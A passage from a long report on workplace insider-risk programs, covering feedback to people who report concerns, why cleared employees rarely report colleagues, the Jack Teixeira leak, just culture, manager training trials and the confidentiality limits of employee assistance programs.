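### What the reporter hears back

Rowe describes an employee who emails a concern and gets an automatic reply that someone will look at it within 24 hours. The employee hears nothing more, and the behavior continues. The employee doesn't know whether to report it again and loses confidence in the process.

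The EU directive sets deadlines that would prevent this. An organization must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. The rules cover companies with 50 or more workers. Most behavioral concerns don't involve a breach of EU law, so the rules don't apply to them, but a company could apply the same deadlines to its hub.

The directive's definition of feedback would be harder for a hub to apply, because it requires telling reporters what action the organization has taken or plans to take, and why. That is reasonable for a complaint about unsafe products, but a coworker has no right to know that a colleague is in counseling. *Whistleblowing in the civil service* (2024), from Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, advises organizations to give regular updates and to be clear about what they can't disclose. A hub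 might write that it has looked into the matter, can't share the result and would like to hear if the behavior happens again. A progress note after two weeks would also help, since the median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, up from 21 a year earlier.

People who report a concern need protection from retaliation as well as updates on their report. The EU's definition of retaliation includes indirect acts and omissions, so leaving someone off a good project can count, though this is hard to prove. Organizations in NAVEX's data substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints, compared with a median of 44% for reports in general. The figures don't show whether most of the complaints were wrong or the investigations were weak. A company can avoid relying on complaints by having someone outside the reporter's chain of command check the reporter's pay, duties and performance reviews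 six months after the report.

### Mistaken, biased and malicious reports

A typical program confirms 44% of its reports, so more than half go unconfirmed. Most of those could still be honest. The reporter may have misread an innocent act, or been right about something that left no evidence. The EU directive protects reporters who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. The same test is sensible for a hub, because employees who expect punishment for a mistake will wait until they are certain.

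Bias is harder to spot in a single report than across many. The person receiving a report can remove remarks about accent or background and ask whether the remaining facts would matter if anyone else had done the same. Once a year, the hub can check whether some groups are the subject of far more reports that turn up no problem. If so, it should change the wording or the training and treat the next such report with more care.

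When a report looks malicious, the hub should first check the facts, since a coworker with a grudge may still be right. The company should discipline the reporter only if it can show that they knew the report was false, and someone other than the original investigator should make that decision.

CISA's companion form for investigators is little help here. It calls the colleague a "person of interest" and includes questions about motivation, policy violations, how the suspicious activity was detected, and whether the person needs closer monitoring. It has no question about whether the reporter saw the activity first-hand or whether there could be an innocent explanation. A company that adopts the form should add both, along with a way to record that a report was unfounded. The form does include a question about whether the reporting pathway worked, which many companies would forget to ask.

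### Welfare, security and misconduct

A concern that a colleague isn't coping should reach someone who can help, such as a manager, HR or an employee assistance program. A security violation should reach the hub quickly, before logs expire. A complaint that the company has broken the law or misled the public has to go to someone the accused executives don't control. INWO's guidance on handling concerns calls for a senior investigator who isn't involved in the issues raised. US intelligence agencies have an inspector general for such complaints. Congress created the office in 2010 partly to strengthen whistleblower protections, according to the IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). California requires large frontier AI developers to provide an internal channel for certain safety concerns.

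Suppose instead that all three kinds of report reach the same investigators. An engineer complains that her company misreported a safety test, and the analyst who receives the complaint looks up her name. The hub already has a coworker's note that she has been angry and withdrawn, and an alert that she downloaded a large set of test results. She was angry about the test and downloaded the results as evidence, but to the analyst she looks like someone well along the critical path. The company may investigate her instead of the test, and it may not notice that this is retaliation.

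If an employee mentions that a friend seems depressed and the friend loses access to his work the next day, nobody on that team is likely to report a welfare concern again. A security concern can also go to the wrong place. A counselor who learns of a stolen laptop may have a duty of confidentiality, so the hub may never hear about it.

Employees shouldn't need to understand the organization chart to report a concern to the right place. A single web page can let them choose whether the concern is about a person, information or systems, or something the company has done, and send each type to a different inbox. The National Audit Office recommends training the people who take concerns to advise on the right route. Some reports will still arrive in the wrong place or contain two concerns, such as a colleague who is drinking heavily and has also shared his password. In that case, the insider-risk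 hub needs to know about the password, but whoever is helping him can keep the rest private unless someone's safety is at risk.

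## Why colleagues report or stay silent

Most people say they would report a colleague who put their organization at risk, but few seem to do it. Much of the research on why people don't report comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies people who hold US security clearances. Employees in its studies held back mostly because they couldn't see how a colleague's drinking or debts threatened national security, and because they feared what the security office would do to the person.

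### What people with clearances would report

In polling that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, about four-fifths of the public said they would report a coworker who broke security rules. Half of those said they would report immediately, while the rest would first ask the coworker to stop and report only if the behavior continued.

Security records suggest much less reporting. Researchers reviewed a random sample of 4,721 files from periodic reinvestigations, the repeat background checks on people who already have clearances. Interviews with coworkers revealed a possible problem in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the agency, and interviews with supervisors did so in 2% to 5%. Most people in those files probably had no problem to report, so a study of 864 cases in which someone lost a clearance is better evidence. Supervisors supplied 13% of the damaging information about military personnel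 and 4% or 5% of it about civilians and contractors. Coworkers supplied about 1% at most. Some of this information, such as debts, may not have been visible at work, but coworkers see each other every day, and it's hard to believe they noticed so little.

Wood and Marshall-Mies ran six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers at two military bases and an intelligence agency to find out what kept people from reporting. Both supervisors and coworkers said they would report stolen secrets or violence at work, but they were much less willing to report heavy drinking, a failing marriage or a mental illness. One supervisor guessed that 100 such cases go unreported for every one that is reported. A coworker described a man who reeked of alcohol in the elevator. Everyone knew, and he was still drinking after his managers had disciplined him.

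People stayed silent partly because they saw these as private troubles with no clear link to espionage, and partly because they expected the response to be out of proportion. "With Security, it's the death penalty!" one supervisor joked, whereas human resources had a range of milder penalties. Supervisors felt that they lost control of a case once they reported it and could no longer help the person. Coworkers complained that they never heard what happened next, and some believed that senior people escaped discipline anyway. One participant had reported that she thought a woman shouldn't hold a clearance, but investigators dismissed her concern. The woman had a breakdown soon afterwards. The participant said she would think two or three times before speaking up again.

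These groups were small, and security staff at each site chose whom to invite, so they probably included few people who deeply distrusted security. Participants also said they would report anything serious, but they might not do so in practice. Coworkers of the Navy spy Jerry Whitworth saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, and none of them reported it before his arrest. But coworkers do sometimes report what they see. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, came under investigation after a coworker saw him carry a package of top-secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon. His supervisor already thought he was a liar and a poor worker, but hadn't suspected a security problem until then.

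Two scholars who reviewed the wider literature for PERSEREC differed on how much an employer can increase reporting. Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood not to inform on friends, and that written rules are unlikely to overcome this when the matter is a colleague's drinking or spending. Robert Giacalone also expected little reporting, but thought that clearer rules, training with examples and protection for people who report would raise it slightly. The focus groups support Sarbin on private troubles, but they also give Giacalone some support, since participants said they would be more willing to report if someone explained the connection to security.

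The problem seems to have lasted. Sixteen years later, experts interviewed for PERSEREC (2019) still wanted clearer policy, more training with realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted the department to hold people accountable for failing to report. That might help with obvious violations, but the threat of punishment doesn't reduce the fear of ruining a colleague's career. It also gives someone who has already kept quiet for a month a reason to stay quiet.

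### Witnesses in other workplaces

The seriousness of the act matters outside security too. In 1992, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from abuses by management, surveyed 13,432 of them about wrongdoing they had seen in the past year. Wood and Marshall-Mies give the results for four kinds of misconduct:

| What the employee saw | Number who saw it | Share who reported it |
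|---|---|---|
| Someone taking a bribe or kickback | 23 | 78% |
| Theft of federal funds | 47 | 53% |
| Theft of federal property | 140 | 37% |
| Someone using an official position for personal benefit | 281 | 35% |

The bribery figure comes from only 23 people, but the general pattern fits what the focus groups said. Employees also had reason to fear the consequences, since about two-fifths of those who reported any kind of wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it.

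Later studies found similar fears. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They mostly worried about getting a bad reputation and damaging relationships. In *The courage to speak out* (Cole, Bersick and Skarbek, 2019), most of the nurses surveyed said they spoke up about unsafe care, but nearly 10% had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. This was a convenience sample, so the true share could be higher or lower. Managers appear to make a difference. ECI's *The Link Between Supervisor Leadership and Workplace Behaviors* (2019), part of a regular survey on business ethics, found that employees whose supervisors had strong leadership skills were more likely to trust their workplace's reporting system.

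Witnesses may also stay silent because each expects someone else to act. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. But if five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. Real crowds may do even better. In security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, someone stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when the crowd was larger (Philpot and colleagues, 2020).

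Evidence that bystanders help in street fights is less reassuring for an insider-risk program than it sounds. A colleague's odd behavior, unlike a street fight, usually isn't obviously an emergency. One person may also be able to break up a fight, but if five coworkers have each seen part of a problem and only one speaks up, the hub may get only a fifth of the picture.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, for posting top-secret documents on Discord, a chat platform. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence. His job was to maintain classified networks, which gave him access to intelligence reports that he had no work reason to read. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions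 on which people in his unit noticed him looking for such material:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on top-secret sites. | Someone told his supervisor, and nobody wrote it down. |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. | They told him to shred the note but didn't check what it said or whether he shredded it. They wrote a memo and ordered him to stop taking notes and doing research he didn't need for his work. |
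| October 25, 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be top-secret information. | They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote another memo. |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again. | They wrote a third memo and told more senior squadron leaders about three of the four incidents. After some discussion, the unit gave security officials a heavily toned-down account, without the memos. |

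The inspectors concluded that three people in his supervisory chain knew they had to report this to security officials and deliberately didn't. Members of the unit feared that security might "overreact", the same fear the focus groups had described twenty years earlier. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that there was no evidence his supervisors knew he was leaking. They may have thought they were protecting a curious young airman from losing his career for reading too much.

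His curiosity had an innocent explanation at first. The unit encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the networks mattered. Some members also believed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever was on the system. By October, however, he appeared to be ignoring a direct order, and by January he had gone back to the same material after a second order. Colleagues could report this behavior without guessing at his motives.

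According to the Inspector General, a full report of any of these incidents at the time would probably have led officials to restrict his access and could have shortened the leak by several months. It couldn't have prevented the leak, because the FBI thinks he began posting in February 2022, months before the first incident. But he seems to have posted only retyped text until about January 2023, when he began posting photographs of documents. A report in September might have stopped him before then. The Air Force already had a hub to combine this kind of information, but the memos never reached it.

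The rules made it easier to stay silent. They differed on whether people should report to a supervisor or to a security official, and some members thought that telling a supervisor was enough. PERSEREC had seen that overlapping rules might be a problem, and *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, by Wood, Crawford and Lang, had compared the government's reporting policies to see where they overlapped and which took precedence. Formal discipline was also slow for airmen on federal orders like Teixeira, because the unit had to coordinate it with a squadron in Maryland, and a supervisor could avoid that process by writing a memo.

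Afterwards, 15 airmen faced disciplinary or administrative action, and the wing commander lost his command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The inspectors also held group sessions with 199 members of the wing, 80% of whom thought the security training was ineffective and wanted group discussions instead. Coworkers in the 2003 focus groups had asked for much the same thing.

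### How organizations explain away warning signs

Other organizations have also noticed a problem and done little about it, as Teixeira's unit did. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Two of their ten lessons are that organizations should not assume they will read red flags correctly, or that serious insider problems happen only to others.

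Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. During his medical training, he had alarmed people around him by expressing sympathy for violent extremism. A Senate inquiry later found that an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb". His official evaluations nevertheless praised him, and the Army promoted him.

Managers often have practical reasons to prefer a harmless explanation for an employee's behavior. In a 1991 study that Wood and Marshall-Mies describe, military security managers said people worried about hurting an employee's career and about whether the unit could still do its job. They also thought problems made leaders look bad. The same managers rated supervisors' willingness to report at 5.8 out of 10 and coworkers' at 3.2. A manager who is short of staff, likes the employee and expects blame for the problem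 will probably delay reporting it.

Waiting also gets easier each time. If the first incident led to nothing, the second looks like more of the same. In Teixeira's case, the memos may have made this worse, since a supervisor who has written one can feel he has dealt with the matter. An organization can partly guard against this by deciding in advance how to respond to repeat incidents. For example, it could require managers to tell the hub whenever someone breaks the same security instruction twice, even if they think there is a good explanation, which they can include in the report.

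Bunn and Sagan's cases all ended badly, as did the cases behind the critical path figures, but in most workplaces the harmless explanation is usually right. Teixeira's unit made the mistake of settling on that explanation without letting anyone outside the squadron check it.

### Psychological safety and just culture

Amy Edmondson uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks. On such a team, a junior engineer can admit a mistake or question the boss's plan without expecting ridicule or punishment. Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss their errors. Teams that did so also tended to perform better.

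A just culture is a policy on what happens after someone speaks up. The organization doesn't punish honest mistakes but punishes recklessness and sabotage, and employees know beforehand where the line is. The psychologist James Reason, who popularized the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), suggests asking whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual won't do much good, and the organization should look at the situation instead.

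Aviation has used a version of this since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots, controllers and others could report dangerous incidents before they led to a crash.

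The system works because NASA runs it and because it protects pilots who report. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing anything. A pilot who broke a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot hasn't committed another in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, and the FAA learns about hazards it would otherwise have missed.

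### From one's own error to a colleague's conduct

The aviation model also works well for a person's own security mistakes. Suppose an engineer at an AI company pastes a password into a public chat, or lends a coworker her login for an hour. If she reports it that afternoon, the company can change the password before anyone misuses it. If she expects to be fired, she may say nothing. The company loses very little by promising not to punish people who promptly report an honest lapse. It may also discover that the coworker had a bad reason for borrowing the login.

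Reporting a colleague differs from a pilot's report to NASA because most of the consequences fall on someone else. The pilot's report protects the pilot, but a coworker who writes to the hub gains nothing. Protecting her from retaliation doesn't remove her main worry, which is what will happen to her colleague. The hub also can't remove the colleague's name, since it needs to know whom to look at. And aviation's protection excludes deliberate violations, while insider-risk programs most need reports of deliberate theft and sabotage.

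A company that wants coworkers to report each other has to make the likely consequences for the person reported fair and predictable. It could publish a few invented cases showing what happens after a report, including one that ends with a short conversation and no record in the personnel file. It could also promise that nobody will lose their job over a report alone. It can't promise leniency to someone who turns out to be stealing, but most of the people coworkers report won't be stealing.

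Airlines have something closer to this for drinking. Under a program called HIMS, colleagues, union volunteers or managers can steer a pilot with an alcohol problem into treatment. The pilot has to give up privacy and stop flying for a time, but knows roughly what will happen and can return later under medical supervision. A colleague who speaks up can reasonably believe that doing so may save the pilot's career.

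Psychological safety has a different limit. It describes how people behave within a team, and a close team can be very open with its own members but closed to everyone else. People in Teixeira's unit did speak up, each time telling his supervisor what they had seen or heard. The information stopped when it had to go outside the squadron to people the squadron didn't trust. More openness within the team would probably have changed little, but a security officer whom the supervisors knew and trusted might have made a large difference. Similarly, some coworkers in the focus groups said they would go to security because they knew people there, while others said they wouldn't because they knew no one there.

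### What the number of reports can show

An organization may receive few reports because it has few problems or because its employees keep quiet. In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Edmondson found that units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates, most likely because their nurses were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. With so few units, the result is only suggestive.

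The federal survey shows the same effect on a much larger scale. In 1983, 23% of employees had seen serious fraud, waste or abuse in the past year, and 30% of those had reported it. By 1992, only 18% had seen any, but 50% of those had reported it. Multiplying the two gives the share of all employees who made a report:

- 1983: 0.23 × 0.30 ≈ 6.9%
- 1992: 0.18 × 0.50 = 9.0%

Reporting rose by about 30% while the wrongdoing people saw fell by more than a fifth. An official who counted only reports would have thought wrongdoing was increasing. The survey showed both changes because people answered anonymously about what they had seen as well as what they had reported. Any company with enough staff to keep the answers anonymous can do the same.

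Some evidence suggests that companies with more internal reports later face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed more than a million reports that US public companies had received through systems run by NAVEX. In their summary for *Harvard Business Review*, a one-standard-deviation increase in system use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years. This is somewhat surprising, because one would expect a company with more misconduct to have both more reports and more lawsuits.

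Fraud investigators also depend heavily on people speaking up. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from its members every two years. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 frauds. Tips exposed 43% of them, over three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. About half of the tips came from employees, and many of the rest from customers and suppliers. The 43% can't show how often people who know about a fraud report it, because the data leaves out frauds that coworkers kept quiet about and nobody else discovered.

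Neither study proves that encouraging reports reduces harm. At a well-run company, employees may trust the reporting system and managers may treat customers fairly, and the fair treatment alone could explain why there are fewer lawsuits. A company with good lawyers might both promote its hotline and settle cases cheaply. Stubben and Welch could adjust for factors like company size, but it's much harder to adjust for good management. Lawsuits and accounting fraud also differ from sabotage and the theft of trade secrets, which may give coworkers less to notice.

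Reporting probably still helps in some cases, since the coworker who saw Pollard leave with the package told investigators something they didn't know. But it is doubtful that this justifies setting a target for the number of reports. A company could easily meet such a target by urging staff to report every colleague who seems unhappy, which would give staff a good reason to stop talking to each other.

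## What managers are trained to notice and do

A manager is often the first person who could notice a change in an employee's work. The manager also decides that employee's duties, leave and ratings, so the change may be a reaction to something the manager did. Good training prepares managers for both situations. It draws on insider-risk guidance, which mostly covers what to record and report, and on workplace mental health courses, which teach managers how to talk to someone who is struggling.

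### Observer and cause

A manager knows what an employee agreed to deliver and how well they did the same work last year, though coworkers may know more about the employee's private life.

CERT's *Guide to Managing Insider Risk* describes disgruntlement as a recurring factor in insider cases, particularly IT sabotage and workplace violence. CERT traces it to unmet expectations, such as a disappointing raise, a loss of authority, work demands that seem unfair, or a feeling of being treated badly by a supervisor. Managers decide most of these things, or at least tell employees about them.

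In one of CERT's cases, managers at a government agency asked a lead software engineer to document her code and put it under central control after serious problems with her team's product. She then learned that the agency planned to outsource the work, demote her, cut her pay and move her to another office. She began writing the code obscurely to make the handover harder. The agency denied her grievance. Before resigning, she deleted the only known copy of the source code from her laptop and kept an encrypted copy. The software was part of a safety-related system already in use. The agency couldn't fix bugs in it, and she took nine months to hand over the key.

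CERT's main lesson is that the agency should have set and enforced clear rules for software development. Such rules would probably have saved the code. But her managers also left her in charge of a system they were about to take away. CERT advises organizations to treat change as a source of stress and tell people what to expect. A manager trained to do that might have had someone else secure a copy of the code, then explained the plan to her in person.

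The two roles conflict most when an employee is angry with the manager. A manager who has just refused someone leave may see the anger as a flaw in the employee. Managers should first ask themselves what they have recently changed for this person. If they are the likely cause of the anger, HR or another manager should talk to the employee instead.

### What good training teaches

Training should start by teaching managers to compare a person's behavior with what is usual for that person. Eating lunch alone is normal for an engineer who has always done it, but may not be for one who has suddenly stopped joining the team. *A Framework for Protecting and Promoting Employee Mental Health* (Hammer, Dimoff and colleagues, 2024) lists six things that supervisors can learn to do. Three are everyday habits: emotional support, practical support and setting an example. The others are reducing stigma,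 recognizing warning signs and responding to them. The everyday habits make the others possible, because a manager who only discusses deadlines with someone has little basis for noticing a change in their behavior.

The next step is a prompt, private conversation. The RESPECT course, a four-hour class tested on managers in an Australian fire service, teaches how to hold one. According to *Workplace mental health training works*, the National Elf Service's appraisal of that trial, managers should keep in regular contact, act early, listen with empathy, encourage the person to seek help and arrange the next talk before the first one ends. They should offer "practical help, not psychotherapy", which might mean moving a deadline, changing a shift or mentioning the company's counseling service.

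Managers then write down what they saw and heard, without a diagnosis. The Behavioral Threat Analysis Center's *Objective Reporting* (2025), a one-page Defense Department bulletin for insider-threat staff, pairs interpretations with the observations behind them. "She was intoxicated" becomes "She smelled of alcohol", and "She responded angrily" becomes "She raised her voice in response". A second witness could confirm either observation, and an analyst who reads that she smelled of alcohol can consider that she may have had one drink at lunch.

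The bulletin is less useful on what is worth recording. Its examples include shaking a leg and clearing one's throat, which many people do in meetings with their boss. It also lists words as carrying only 7% of a message about feelings, tone 38%, and movement and posture 55%. These figures come from a 1967 paper on messages that contradict themselves, and the center concedes that real life may differ. Managers should generally pay more attention to what employees tell them than to their posture.

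The manager also has to decide whether to refer the matter to the hub. Managers must refer threats and clear security violations immediately, even if the employee's explanation sounds good. The manager and HR usually handle problems such as missed deadlines or a divorce. When managers are unsure, they should be able to call the hub and describe the situation without giving a name.

Managers should not investigate on their own. A manager who searches a desk or reads someone's messages may break privacy law, alert a real thief or spoil the evidence. CERT warns that an investigation can damage the reputation or career of someone it later clears. This is especially likely when a manager asks around the office.

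### A sample conversation

In this invented example, Ben designs circuits at a chip company and has worked for Ruth for three years. Six weeks ago, Ruth gave the job of team lead to someone else. Ben normally reviews colleagues' designs within a day, but in the past month four reviews have each taken him more than a week. On Tuesday he walked out of a planning meeting.

Ruth finds a private room and starts with what she has seen. "Your last four reviews each took over a week, and you left on Tuesday halfway through the meeting. That isn't like you, so I wanted to ask how things are." She doesn't tell him that he seems depressed or has an attitude problem, since he would probably deny it.

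Ben says he's fine, just busy. Ruth asks what is taking up his time. After a pause, he tells her his father is in a hospital two hours away. Then he adds, "And I don't know why I bother, after the team lead thing."

Ruth says, "I should have told you before I announced it. I'll go through my reasons with you on Thursday, and if you still think it was unfair, HR can look at it without me." Many managers would have started defending the decision right then. She offers to give two of his reviews to a colleague and mentions the counseling service, but she doesn't ask about his own health.

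Ben says he has already been working from the hospital. The company's remote login is slow, so he has been emailing design files to his personal account.

Ruth now has a security violation to report, however understandable it is. "Thanks for telling me," she says. "Please don't send any more, and don't delete the ones you've sent. I have to tell the security team today. I'll say the login was too slow, and I don't need to mention your father." If she had learned about the files some other way and suspected theft, she should have gone to the hub before speaking to him. They agree to talk again the following Wednesday, and she sends this note:

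> Ben told me today that he has emailed design files to his personal account so he could work remotely. He said the company login was too slow. I asked him to stop and not to delete anything. I haven't checked which files he sent. I turned him down for team lead six weeks ago, and he told me he is unhappy about it.

The last sentence makes Ben look worse, but Ruth includes it because the hub needs to know about a possible motive and that he is angry with the person reporting him. Jack Teixeira's unit left out that kind of context when it gave security officials a toned-down account.

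### Trials of manager training

Trials of this kind of training measure how managers behave, how employees feel, and sometimes how much sick leave employees take. None of the trials below measured insider incidents.

The one with the most concrete outcome is the RESPECT trial. Milligan-Saville, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Workplace mental health training for managers and its effect on sick leave*, randomly assigned 128 fire-service managers to take the course at once or to wait. The managers were duty commanders, who each oversee a group of fire stations. The researchers then compared the sick leave of the firefighters under them over six months, using anonymized records:

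| Share of working hours lost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related sick leave, trained managers | 1.56% | 1.28% |
| Work-related sick leave, waiting list | 0.95% | 1.23% |
| Other sick leave, trained managers | 4.97% | 5.45% |
| Other sick leave, waiting list | 5.27% | 5.58% |

The change in work-related leave came to 6.45 hours per employee over the six months, and the researchers estimated a return of £9.98 for every pound spent. Other sick leave rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

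This result is fragile. The two groups started with very different levels of work-related leave and ended with similar ones, which could have happened without any training if one group had started in an unusually bad period and the other in an unusually good one. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and only 44 of the 128 managers provided data for the main analysis. According to the National Elf Service, a second statistical model showed no effect on work-related leave, but firefighters under trained managers were less likely to take other sick leave in that model.

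The evidence on what the managers did is somewhat clearer. Before the course, 76% of the trained group said they had made the first contact the last time someone was off work with a mental health problem. Six months later, all 19 trained managers who answered the survey said they had, compared with 67% of managers on the waiting list. But the sample was small and the answers were self-reported. The trained managers' confidence had lasted, but their gains in knowledge had faded.

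Other research also shows more change in managers than in their employees. *Effectiveness of training workplace managers to understand and support the mental health* (2018) pooled ten controlled trials. Training improved managers' knowledge by 0.73 standard deviations and their supportive behavior, which was mostly self-reported, by 0.59. The few studies that measured employees' symptoms found no significant effect. Cochrane's *Effects of training supervisors on employees' stress, absenteeism, and well-being*, a 2019 review of 21 studies, covered a wider range of courses and found no considerable effect on stress or absence. Most of that evidence was of very low quality, so the review could have missed a real benefit.

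Online courses are cheaper, but many managers don't finish them. Gayed, Bryan and colleagues (2019) compared 87 managers who were offered a course called HeadCoach with 123 on a waiting list. The managers' behavior improved, but their employees' distress didn't change. About 37% of those offered the course completed every module, according to ISHN's *Online training helps managers support employee mental health*. In *Efficacy of a digital mental health training program for workplace managers*, a trial with 300 managers, 56% finished. Three months later, those offered the course were still more confident than the other managers, but the trial didn't survey their employees.

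*With a little help from my boss* (2018), a Canadian trial, may be the most relevant study for an insider-risk program. Researchers randomly assigned managers to a three-hour course or a waiting list, then asked employees what had changed. Employees of trained managers reported more support, more encouragement to use the help available, and more willingness to use it. On the critical-path view, early help might keep a troubled employee from doing harm. However, the trial had only 37 managers and 82 employees, and employees who are willing to seek help may not get it.

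The workplace also affects how much managers gain from a course. In *What factors shape the effectiveness of a leader-focused mental health training?*, Hildenbrand, Topakas and Dimoff (2025) followed 83 leaders in 13 organizations. Confidence rose more among leaders who were keen to learn, especially where people could talk openly about mental health. In *Understanding How Managers Deal With Mental Health at The Workplace*, Schwarz, Schiller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 managers one month and 12 months after a course. The managers liked the course but were ambivalent about using it when a real problem came up. Practicing a conversation like Ruth's might help, and a short refresher seems sensible because the fire-service managers quickly lost what they had learned.

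### How managers get it wrong

Some managers protect their best people. A manager who relies heavily on one engineer has a strong reason to excuse her for sharing a password, even while disciplining a weaker colleague for the same thing. CERT recommends enforcing rules consistently, including against management, because people who think they are treated worse than others may come to resent the organization. A short list of acts that everyone must report leaves less to the manager's discretion. The company should also help cover the engineer's work if the hub restricts her access, or the manager will still be tempted to keep quiet.

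Other managers use a referral to get rid of someone difficult. CERT warns that unscrupulous people can use a program to make false accusations or target particular employees. It also counts monitoring someone's productivity for a performance review as misuse. A bad-faith referral is hard to spot because most honest referrals also turn out to concern innocent people. Recording only observed behavior doesn't solve this, since a manager can accurately record every late arrival by one employee and ignore everyone else's.

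Whenever a manager refers an employee, the hub should therefore ask whether the employee has complained about the manager or is in a dispute with them, and check the answer with HR. It should also ask whether others on the team have done what the employee was referred for. If the real problem is poor work, the case belongs in the ordinary performance process, where the employee can see the criticism and answer it. Discipline for knowingly false reports should apply to managers too.

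Some managers have too many employees to know any of them well. Talking with each employee for half an hour a week takes four hours with eight employees and 15 hours with 30, which few managers can spare. In a fast-growing company, the number of employees per manager can climb within months. The trained commanders in the fire-service analysis had about 49 employees each, so a manager with a large group can probably still learn to call someone who is off sick. Noticing that a quiet person has become quieter takes more regular contact. A company with teams that large could train a senior engineer on each team to hold the weekly talks and tell the manager when something seems wrong.

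## Employee assistance and other supportive interventions

A company's counseling service is usually an employee assistance program, or EAP. The employer pays for it, and employees can talk to a counselor in confidence about drinking, debt, a divorce or trouble at work. According to *Contextualising the Effectiveness of an Employee Assistance Program Intervention on Psychological Health*, EAPs began as a response to drinking and drug problems, and now also offer services such as mediation and mentoring for supervisors. On the critical-path view, an EAP might relieve the stress that comes before a harmful act, but only if employees trust it enough to use it.

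### How employees reach an EAP

The Department of Justice's *HR Order DOJ 1200.4* describes how the department runs employee assistance programs (EAPs) for its staff. Employees can phone or walk in privately, and they don't need a supervisor's permission for visits outside working hours. Counseling typically lasts six to eight sessions of about an hour, and counselors refer people who need longer treatment elsewhere. The department can't discipline employees just for asking for counseling.

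A supervisor can informally suggest the employee assistance program (EAP) when someone's work gets worse, or when the supervisor hears about a problem the program might help with. A formal referral is in writing and states the performance, conduct or attendance reasons for it.

"Mandatory referral" can mean that a supervisor must refer an employee or that the employee must attend. At the Department of Justice, a supervisor must refer anyone who tests positive for drugs, but attendance is voluntary. Some other employers have made attendance a condition of keeping the job, which is legally risky. HR Dive reported on a lawsuit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) against Weis Markets, an American grocery chain. The company allegedly told a worker who had complained of sexual harassment that she had to complete an EAP referral to stay employed. Weis Markets settled for $75,000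 in June 2024, before the court made any findings. According to the EEOC, the company can no longer require employees to attend when that would involve unlawful medical examinations or questions about disability. It is safer for an employer to insist on acceptable work and let the employee decide whether counseling would help.

### What the counselor may tell the employer

If a supervisor asks whether someone is a client, a Department of Justice counselor must answer that they can neither confirm nor deny it. Before releasing any information, the counselor normally needs a signed consent form that states what will be released, who will receive it, why they need it and when the consent expires.

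After a supervisor refers an employee to an employee assistance program (EAP), the employer often wants to know whether the employee went. Washington State University's *EAP Confidentiality* allows the employer to learn only whether the employee made contact and the dates of any meetings. Some employees may want to share more. *Employee Assistance Program (EAP)*, from the federal Office of Personnel Management, gives the example of someone facing discipline who lets the EAP tell management that they are getting help. The supervisor might then delay discipline to see whether the person's work improves.

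Exceptions to confidentiality in cases of danger vary. The Department of Justice's counselors may disclose what is necessary to prevent an imminent crime that threatens death or serious injury, to deal with a medical emergency, or to report suspected abuse where state law requires it. The University of Missouri System's *If I talk to an Employee Assistance Program (EAP) counselor* also lists court orders and clients who may harm themselves as exceptions. OPM describes a broader duty to tell the police about crimes, or threats of crimes, that would hurt someone else or cause "substantial property damage".

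Suppose a client tells a counselor that he is going to wipe his employer's servers. Under OPM's description, the counselor might have to call the police, but the Department of Justice's exception would apply only if the damage could kill or seriously injure someone. If he planned to take source code to a competitor, neither exception would clearly apply.

Adding an exception to confidentiality for theft of trade secrets would probably be a mistake, because counselors have to explain such limits before they start. A client who was thinking about theft would know not to mention it, and other clients might conclude that the counselor works for security.

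### Separating counselors from the hub

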